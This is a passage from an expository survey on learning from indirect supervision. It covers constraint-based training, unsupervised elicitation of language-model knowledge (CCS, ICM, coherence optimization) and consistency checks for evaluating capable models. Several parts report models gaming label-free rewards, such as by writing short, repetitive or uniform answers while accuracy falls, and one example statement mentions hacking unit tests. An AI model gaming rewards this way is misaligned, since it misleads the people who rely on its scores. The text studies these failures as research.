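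Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a part-of-speech tagger from counts, such as the number of nouns in a stretch of text. If each word has a fixed probability of being a noun, the probabilities for the words in a stretch should add up to its noun count on average. The program estimates these probabilities by regression over many stretches. This requires the strong assumption that a word's tag does not depend on its context, so "run" is equally likely to be a noun in every sentence. For long stretches, this method, moment estimation, reached high accuracy sooner than an approximate form of likelihood training, but the likelihood method typically overtook it with more training.

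The estimate converges to the right answer if the matrix has full column rank and the model class includes the correct distribution. A weaker condition on the matrix can be enough, since the signal only has to determine the averages that the model uses. The annotator who confuses dogs and wolves, for example, provides enough information to train a model that only has to recognize cats.

### Compatibility and the remaining labels

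Several models may satisfy a constraint, and a few labels can then distinguish between them. Balcan and Blum (2009) analyze this use of constraints with labels in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*. They define a compatibility function χ(f, x) between 0 and 1, which measures how well model f satisfies the constraint on input x. Its average over the data is the model's compatibility, and 1 minus this average is its unlabeled error rate. If the constraint is that two models agree on each example, the unlabeled error rate is the share of examples on which they disagree.

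Unlabeled data rules out models with a high unlabeled error rate, and labels are needed only to choose among the rest. Suppose there are N models, one of which is correct and fully satisfies the constraint. Let N′ be the number of models with an unlabeled error rate of at most e. To find a model with a true error rate of at most e, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / e unlabeled examples

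(ln N′ + ln(2/δ)) / e labeled examples

If there are a million models and e and δ are both 0.05, the first formula gives 351 unlabeled examples. If the constraint leaves ten models, the second gives 120 labeled examples. If every model satisfies the constraint, N′ is still a million and the second formula gives 351 labeled examples, so the constraint, though true, does not reduce the number of labels needed.

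Sometimes the remaining models differ so much that even fewer labels are enough. If only the correct classifier and its opposite remain, one label decides between them. Balcan and Blum prove that a single labeled example can be enough to train two linear classifiers that each see a different part of the input. Their proof assumes that the two parts are independent once the label is known, which makes agreement between the classifiers strong evidence about the label.

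If the correct model violates the constraint on a share t of the data, the learner must also keep other models with a similar share of violations. The number of labels needed then depends on how many models have an unlabeled error rate up to t + 2e. If the constraint is badly wrong, the correct model can rank below many others, and using unlabeled data then does harm. To limit this harm, Balcan and Blum suggest alternating between this ranking and one made without unlabeled data. The correct model's position in the combined list is then at most about twice its position in whichever ranking places it higher, which adds only a constant to the logarithm in the bound.

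Complex constraints can also require more unlabeled data. When the set of models is infinite, the number of unlabeled examples needed depends on the complexity of both the constraint and the models.

### Incidental supervision and its value

These theories assume that someone has already found a useful signal. *Incidental Supervision* (Roth, 2020) argues that many such signals exist independently of the task. For example, a name tends to appear in English and Russian news at the same times, which helps match "Hussein" with its Russian spelling. But "Iraq" may appear at similar times, so the signal works only in combination with others, such as similar pronunciation. Roth includes constraint-driven learning and posterior regularization among the ways to combine such signals.

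Another of Roth's examples is a program that translates questions into database queries. A person says whether the database returned the right answer instead of writing the correct query. Several queries can fit this feedback. For "What is two plus two?", both addition and multiplication return 4, but other questions would distinguish them.

It would be useful to know a signal's value before training on it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, propose a measure called PABI. If there are N possible labeling rules and nothing favors any of them, the uncertainty about which is right is ln N. Let H be the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. The informativeness of the signal is then

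√(1 − H / ln N)

which is 0 for a useless signal and 1 for one that determines the rule. If a share m of the labels is missing, the formula becomes √(1 − m). For random errors, it depends on the error rate and the number of possible labels. With ten labels, a data set with 20% wrong labels has an informativeness of 0.77, the same as one with 41% of its labels missing.

In experiments on named-entity recognition and question answering, PABI correlated strongly and positively with the actual improvement from each signal. *PInKS* (2022) later used PABI for a commonsense reasoning task and found that automatically produced labels were much less informative when their precision was lower.

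The measure cannot fully replace experiments. Estimating the error rate usually requires some correct labels, and He and colleagues leave errors that depend on the input to future work. The measure is also a single number, so it does not show which classes a signal fails to separate. A signal that never distinguishes two rare classes could score well and still be useless for a task that depends on telling them apart.

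### Why training can fail

Training on constraints can produce a wrong model for three reasons, and more unlabeled data helps with some of them more than others.

| What is missing | Earlier example | Effect of more unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Every group contains one cat and one dog | None, because swapping the classes still fits |
| Enough data | Two districts with vote shares of 55% and 45% | Reduces the error in the estimates |
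| An optimizer that finds the solution | A dependency parser that starts from uniform probabilities | May help, but often does not |

These correspond to three of Liang and Klein's four sources of error, all except approximation error.

Whether a constraint identifies the right model also depends on the data, so the kind of data can matter more than the amount. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' 2026 damped-pendulum experiments, for example, the data lacked variety in velocity, and more clips of the same motion would not have added it.

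An optimizer can also fail because it minimizes a convenient substitute for the visible error rate. Cour and colleagues use a convex loss that raises the average score of the candidate labels and lowers the scores of the others. They assume that the correct label is the most frequent candidate, but show that minimizing the loss can still select a different one. In an example with four labels, label 1 is in 73 of every 125 candidate sets and label 2 is in 72, yet minimizing the loss selects label 2, and more data would not change this. Minimizing the loss does select the correct label if each input has only one possible label and the ambiguity degree is below 1.

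### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantees depend on the learner's assumptions about the signal. In the randomized survey, suppose people answer truthfully with probability 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.2. If the true share of "yes" is 30%, the reported share is 44%. The original formula converts this to an estimate of 20%, and surveying more people makes us more certain of the wrong number. Raghunathan and colleagues note that if no set of true shares could produce the observed signals, moment estimation and maximum likelihood give different answers even with unlimited data. Such a disagreement can reveal a mistake, but the two methods agree here because a true share of 20% would explain the reported answers perfectly.

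The results of Liu and Dietterich and of Wang and colleagues also assume that the model class contains a perfect classifier. Without one, the model with the fewest visible errors may not be the most accurate. Consider two imperfect classifiers of faces:

| Classifier | True error rate | Share of errors that are visible | Visible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 6% |

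Training on candidate sets would choose the second classifier, although it makes three times as many errors. The bound from the ambiguity degree still holds. With a degree of 0.8, it limits the second classifier's true error rate to at most 6% / 0.2 = 30%. A perfect classifier would have no visible errors, so training would choose it over both.

Even when their assumptions are true, the theorems give upper limits on the error rather than predictions of it. The general bound of Wang and colleagues falls roughly as 1/√n for n examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Better rates are possible for particular signals. Liu and Dietterich's bound for candidate sets falls roughly as 1/n, and *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates* (2021) proves that the error can fall exponentially under further assumptions. The conditions for learning can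 also be stricter than a particular data set needs, because Wang and colleagues require the classes to be separated at every possible input, including those that may never occur in practice.

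## Training language models on coherent labels of their own

The learning theorems assume a signal that depends on the correct labels. Since 2022, researchers have also trained on labels that a language model produces itself, requiring only that the labels be consistent with each other. They want to use such methods on questions whose answers people cannot check. They hope that a model pretrained to predict large amounts of text already represents the difference between true and false statements.

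### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally) as input. It works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
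2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
3. Train a linear probe to convert these activations into the probability that a text is true.

If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term on the left expresses the constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. The confidence term on the right is a sufficiency term. The table shows why both terms are necessary.

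| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the averages excludes another degenerate solution. A probe that only detected whether a text ends in "Yes" would have a loss of zero while answering yes to every question. After the subtraction, the probe's average score before conversion to a probability is the same for both groups of texts, so it cannot score every "Yes" text high and every "No" text low.

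CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten data sets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that each answer occurred half the time. A linear classifier trained on labels reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

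Opposite answers have the same loss, as the last two rows of the table show, so CCS does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" side without labels, because "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. If true and false were swapped, "A and B" would appear true whenever either part did.

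### Other features that satisfy the constraint

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss allows far more than two solutions. If h is any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k, then p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is a solution. The two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. For 20 questions, all of the roughly one million possible sets of answers have a loss of zero.

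The proof does not show that a linear probe can represent all these answers or that training would find them. That depends largely on salience, or how readily the model's existing representations separate examples along a given feature. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by adding the word "Banana" to a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts by the added word.

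They then replaced the random words with randomly assigned opinions, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may only have detected whether the two opinions in the prompt matched, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents Alice's beliefs. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers as Alice about companies while remaining accurate on other topics.

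The consistency term may also contribute little to the successes of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using consistency, yet its answers largely agreed with those of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis of the original experiments that found PCA to be 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of the useful information seems to come from the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, and salience determines which feature CCS finds.

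Adding more consistency rules may not solve this problem. Language models have to predict text by people with many different beliefs, and a representation of what one group believes can be as consistent as a representation of the truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely more directly on the pretrained model. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels D with a high score

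U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labeled examples) − I(D)

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute each term, the program prompts the model with all the other labeled examples and reads the probability the model gives to label yᵢ. I(D) counts logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both labeled true. The weight α was between 20 and 50.

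Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- A: Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label A, B, C and D true or false. Logic requires A and B to have opposite labels, and likewise C and D, which leaves four. To see how mutual predictability ranks these four, suppose the model gives D a 95% probability of being true when the prompt labels B as true. When the prompt labels B as false, the model gives D a 70% probability of being false, because the labels seem to be reversed. Assume the same numbers for predicting B from D. The last column adds the two log probabilities.

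| A | B | C | D | Mutual predictability of B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | −0.10 |
| True | False | True | False | −0.71 |
| False | True | True | False | −4.20 |
| True | False | False | True | −4.20 |

The two mixed labelings score worst because no single idea of harmlessness explains them. The reversed labeling is coherent but less probable, since the words "true" and "harmless" already have meanings in the model's training text. ICM can therefore distinguish a labeling from its reverse, which CCS cannot, but only if the pretrained model associates these words with the intended concept.

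Checking every possible labeling of thousands of examples is infeasible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and correct any inconsistencies.
2. Pick an example, favoring unlabeled ones that are logically related to labeled ones, and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
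4. Accept the result if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), then return to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. A change that lowers U by 2 therefore has an 82% chance of being accepted at the start and a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting such changes early lets the search escape from a poor set of labels. The final labels then become training data for the same model.

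### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. For GSM8K, the model judges whether solutions to school math problems are correct. For TruthfulQA, it judges whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true. For Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and for the gender task, it predicts which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage of test examples the model labeled correctly.

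| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| One human label per example | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

On Alpaca, each training example had one person's label, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. The result therefore shows that ICM can beat noisy human labels, but doesn't establish that it exceeds careful human judgment. On author gender, five hired annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that their labels could not have taught.

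For a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. To reduce the computation, they replaced the long prompts with fine-tuning, splitting the data into parts and relabeling each part with a model trained on the others. They then trained a reward model on these labels to score the assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

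The logical consistency rules mainly kept the search from giving every example the same label, which is a highly predictable labeling. Without the rules, the search almost always ended this way on Alpaca. It rarely did on TruthfulQA, where removing the rules reduced accuracy only moderately. Starting from eight wrong labels also reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search could revise them.

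ICM failed when the intended concept was not salient. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and defined the better one as the poem that mentioned the sun. The model could not have inferred this preference, so ICM did no better than guessing. Making labels more predictable cannot add information that is missing from both the prompt and the pretrained model.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgments, where competing ethical frameworks make it hard to decide which labels are correct.

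### Simpler methods and hidden labels

ICM's elaborate search may be unnecessary for good results on these tasks. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own direct answers after correcting the logical inconsistencies. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this nearly matched training on a small set of correct labels. For Alpaca, putting one example with a random label in the prompt brought accuracy to within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. The example shows the model what the task is, though its label contains no information about the right answers.

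Part of ICM's apparent gain came from a weak baseline. The original prompts ended with a space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number than a word. On author gender, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by asking the model directly, compared with about 65% in the original experiments. They suspect that prompt differences explain some of this gap. With correct labels, they got about 78%, which leaves little room for improvement over asking directly.

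The TruthfulQA result may also depend on hidden labels. The consistency rule grouped answers by whether their correct labels were the same, so the constraint itself contained information from labels. One group contained several false answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government. The search had to label them all true or all false. The answers contradict one another, so labeling them all true looks improbable, and the model can get every label in the group right by recognizing one obvious mistake.

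When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM program on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. On gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

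The simpler methods also had trouble with more data. With more than ten times as many training examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Keeping one fixed set of generated labels prevented this collapse, but the extra data still helped little or not at all.

### Three stress tests

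These benchmarks favor label-free methods because no feature is more salient than the intended one, the labels are roughly balanced, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets without these advantages. They tested CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting on Llama 3.1 models. ICM needed too much computation, so they substituted bootstrapping, which uses a model's answers from one round to label the examples in the next round's prompt.

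They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a probe on an easy task with known answers in the hope that it works on a harder one. Their easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The task in the first data set was to decide which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. In each version, one of the two solutions, chosen at random, had an irrelevant feature. The table shows the effect on most methods.

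| Added feature | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

A professor's answer is usually good evidence, so it makes some sense for a model trained on ordinary text to follow it. But human opinion would be just as salient in real uses of these methods, including when it is wrong.

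Features that occur naturally in text caused the same problem. On LIAR, a collection of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was true, but most methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. On comments from news sites, most methods labeled toxicity at least as accurately as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Stating the task clearly in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the methods label the right feature.

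Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct examples in the training data. If every training claim is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction in CCS removes the average difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the GSM8K training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, they did as well as on balanced data, or better, when all the solutions were wrong, even though the subtraction should also remove the average difference between true and false in that case.

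A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. The Anthropic blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), by the same researchers, adds that scores were low even on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length.

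For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should score the opinions near the middle. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math solutions. This share is 50% if both have the same distribution of scores, and approaches 100% if all the opinions get the same middle score. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some scored above 0.8 at ranking correct math solutions above wrong ones. CCS largely separated math from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapping ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

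Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help, since the truth might be one of several salient features. They used 128 or 256 probes and reversed any that disagreed with the others on more than half of the examples. Another version gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons. On LIAR, combinations of PCA directions matched the facts more than they matched political leaning, but they did not solve the problem with news comments. Adding labeled number comparisons to the CCS loss did not work reliably either. They also tried the remedy in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and subtracts each group's average, but it hardly improved accuracy when a professor's opinion was present.

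These results do not cover ICM or models fine-tuned on their own labels. They may also slightly overstate how well the probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the layer of the network and the direction that means "true". In real use, nobody would have labels to make these choices or to notice that a method had found the wrong feature.

### Coherence as regularization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

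χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where P comes from the pretrained model and each answer depends on its question and the earlier answers. If the order of the questions does not matter, χ is the log of the joint probability of all the answers. Without its minus sign, it is the number of bits needed to write them down using the model's probabilities as a code. Maximizing coherence therefore favors answers that follow a compact pattern. This is a form of regularization, the preference for simpler models written as R(f) in the formula for constraint training.

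ICM, by contrast, predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. This matters when false answers support one another. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.79 to a pair of correct answers, 0.1 to each of the two pairs that combine a correct answer with an unrelated mistake, and 0.01 to a pair of claims from a conspiracy theory that only occur together.

| Pair of answers | Mutual predictability (bits) | Coherence (bits) |
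|---|---|---|
| Both correct | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Conspiracy theory | 0 | −6.64 |

Mutual predictability is highest for the conspiracy theory, because each claim guarantees the other. Coherence also counts how improbable the first claim is.

The most coherent answers are not always the most accurate, though. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and four other combinations, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, have 0.175 each, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer. If the probabilities are accurate, this answer is right about each food 30% of the time. Mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries are each right 35% of the time, but they are right together only 17.5% of the time.

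Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers learning from some labeled examples with a penalty on long descriptions. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the code for those descriptions comes from the distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the source of the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that source. They acknowledge that this does not show that coherence works better than other kinds of regularization, and they have not compared them experimentally.

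A related bound in the paper shows how demanding such guarantees are. If the correct answers to all the questions take B bits to describe and N of them have labels, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy is at least

1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 1,000 questions, 100 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is above zero only if B is less than about 22 bits, or 0.022 bits per question. The model would already have to give each correct answer a probability of about 98.5%, on average, given the earlier correct answers. Without labels for the task, as in ICM, the bound gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining data can take the place of labels, but support this only with a heuristic argument.

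The theory also assumes that the order of the examples does not change their joint probability. This is true of exact Bayesian inference but only approximately true of language models, and the size of the error is unknown. The correct answers must also be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. Even then, a search for the most coherent set might not find them, since a false set could be more coherent still. The political results of Canavan and colleagues suggest that this is a practical concern.

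Qiu and colleagues tested a search that repeatedly replaces some of a model's answers, using the others as examples in the prompt. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, accuracy on the questions used in the search rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. On new questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed, so they drew half of the new answers using the original prompt.

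In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues applied the search to twelve scientific and four emotional questions. After 2,048 rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the scientific questions in an emotional style and described photosynthesis in terms of "biochemical becoming". They call the setup lightly cherry-picked, but it shows that answers can become coherent by sharing a style.

### Rewards for confidence and agreement

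Coherence can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A majority reward goes to answers that match the most common one. A confidence reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possibilities. These rewards usually compare answers to the same question, while ICM compares labels for different questions.

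Both rewards strengthen preferences the model already has. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 30%, one wrong answer 50% and another 20%. If the reward is the log of an answer's original probability, with an equally weighted KL penalty for moving away from the original model, the best new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones. The correct answer falls to 24% and the likelier wrong answer rises to 66%.

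Average accuracy can still improve. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It is right 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, so its overall accuracy is 52%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%. But the model is now always wrong, with full confidence, on 40 questions that it used to get right some of the time. A majority vote over many answers from the original model would also have scored about 60%, without any training.

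Two May 2025 papers, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al.) and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al.), drew attention to confidence rewards. Wen et al. note that this work focused on math and coding with particular Qwen models. Even random rewards can raise those models' benchmark scores, which Wen et al. attribute to test material in the pretraining data. A higher score from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the confidence reward taught it anything.

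Longer training exposes degenerate solutions. He, Zuo and colleagues found that a model can become fully confident by writing very short or repetitive answers. A model can also get the full majority reward by giving the same output every time, right or wrong. The reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Stopping at peak accuracy requires questions with known answers.

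## Checking capable models against constraints when answers are unknown

People who don't know the correct answers to a set of questions may still know how those answers must relate to each other. Nobody knows how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2040, but the number can't be lower than the number by 2036. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such constraints to test models whose answers people cannot judge directly.

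Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and also gives its negation 60%. If the correct probability of the event is p, the two errors add up to

|0.6 − p| + |0.6 − (1 − p)| ≥ |0.6 + 0.6 − 1| = 0.2

The errors therefore total at least 20 percentage points for any p, and at least one forecast is wrong by 10 points or more. The check does not show which one, and the total can be much larger than 20 points. If p is 95%, the errors are 35 and 55 points, or 90 in total.

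Passing the check proves much less. A model that answers 50% to every question always passes, although its answers contain no information about the events. This model fails a different rule, that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of A and B together, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a model that treats all events as independent coin tosses would give 25% for A and B together and satisfy both rules. Forecasts must obey the laws of probability, but these laws contain no information about the world.

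### Chess, forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than people. Its wins show that it is strong overall, but people can't reliably judge its evaluation of a single position, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four checks:

- Board transformations: rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change the evaluation.
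- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- Recommended moves: playing the program's own preferred move should hardly change the evaluation.
- Position mirroring: exchanging the positions of White and Black should give an equivalent evaluation.

The table shows how often two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

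| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

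Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Searching deliberately for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions with the largest disagreements, found up to nine times as many as testing random positions. A low failure rate on random inputs can therefore make a model seem more reliable than it is.

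Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. For a statement and its negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
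| Same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 improved least on this check, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep finding errors as models get better. But the comparison with the other checks is uneven, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of only 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation.

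They also tested legal decisions, where even experts often disagree about the right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, first with their real criminal records and then with better or worse ones. In 78 cases, it denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. Another model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers rephrased the fact that most influenced this model, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed the other way.

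The bail decisions broke the rules less often than the forecasts did, probably because each suspect's record contained only a few facts. A model can consistently apply a simple rule to such records even if the rule is unjust. The checks also do not account for forecasts that affect events. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, so more than one prediction could turn out to be correct.

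### Inconsistency as an arbitrage profit

The forecasting checks used a different scale for each rule, which makes their results hard to combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured every violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

They treat each forecast as a price. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p gains log(p/F) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − F)) dollars if it does not. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation, the trader moves both prices to 50%. The trader loses 18.2 cents on whichever happens and gains 22.3 cents on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 4.1 cents.

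More generally, let a be the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation. The trader changes these prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same in either case:

2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) = 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b)

Solving for p gives a guaranteed profit of

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

| Event | Negation | Total | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | $0 |
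| 50% | 51% | 101% | $0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 110% | $0.010 |
| 60% | 60% | 120% | $0.041 |
| 89% | 1% | 90% | $0.057 |

The last pair sums to within 10 points of 100%, but it gives the largest profit because the same difference matters more for probabilities near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is at least one cent. A small tolerance is necessary because a model's answers to the same question vary slightly.

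To test whether consistency indicates accuracy, they used ten rules and two sets of questions with known outcomes, 242 from prediction markets and 1,000 based on news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not).

More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. For some rules, including one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but consistency on other rules was a poor guide to accuracy. This may be partly because some rules are easy to satisfy without knowledge. Answering 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, including those for negation and rephrasing, but not the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B).

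This correlation is across forecasters, so it could arise because stronger models are better at both logic and prediction. It doesn't show that an inconsistent answer is more likely to be wrong than a consistent answer from the same model.

### Tests of current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, provides evidence on this point. The test uses the law of total probability. For example, suppose a model gives rain a probability of 30%, and gives a train a 50% chance of being late if it rains and 10% if it does not. The train's overall chance of being late must then be

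0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%

In Potash's questions, the model has to infer the equivalent of the weather from records in the prompt. Every question has an exact correct probability, so Potash could measure consistency and accuracy separately.

Among seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points near 50%. Within every model, answers with larger discrepancies tended to have larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Someone without the correct answers could therefore use the discrepancies to decide which answers to examine first, but would still miss some errors.

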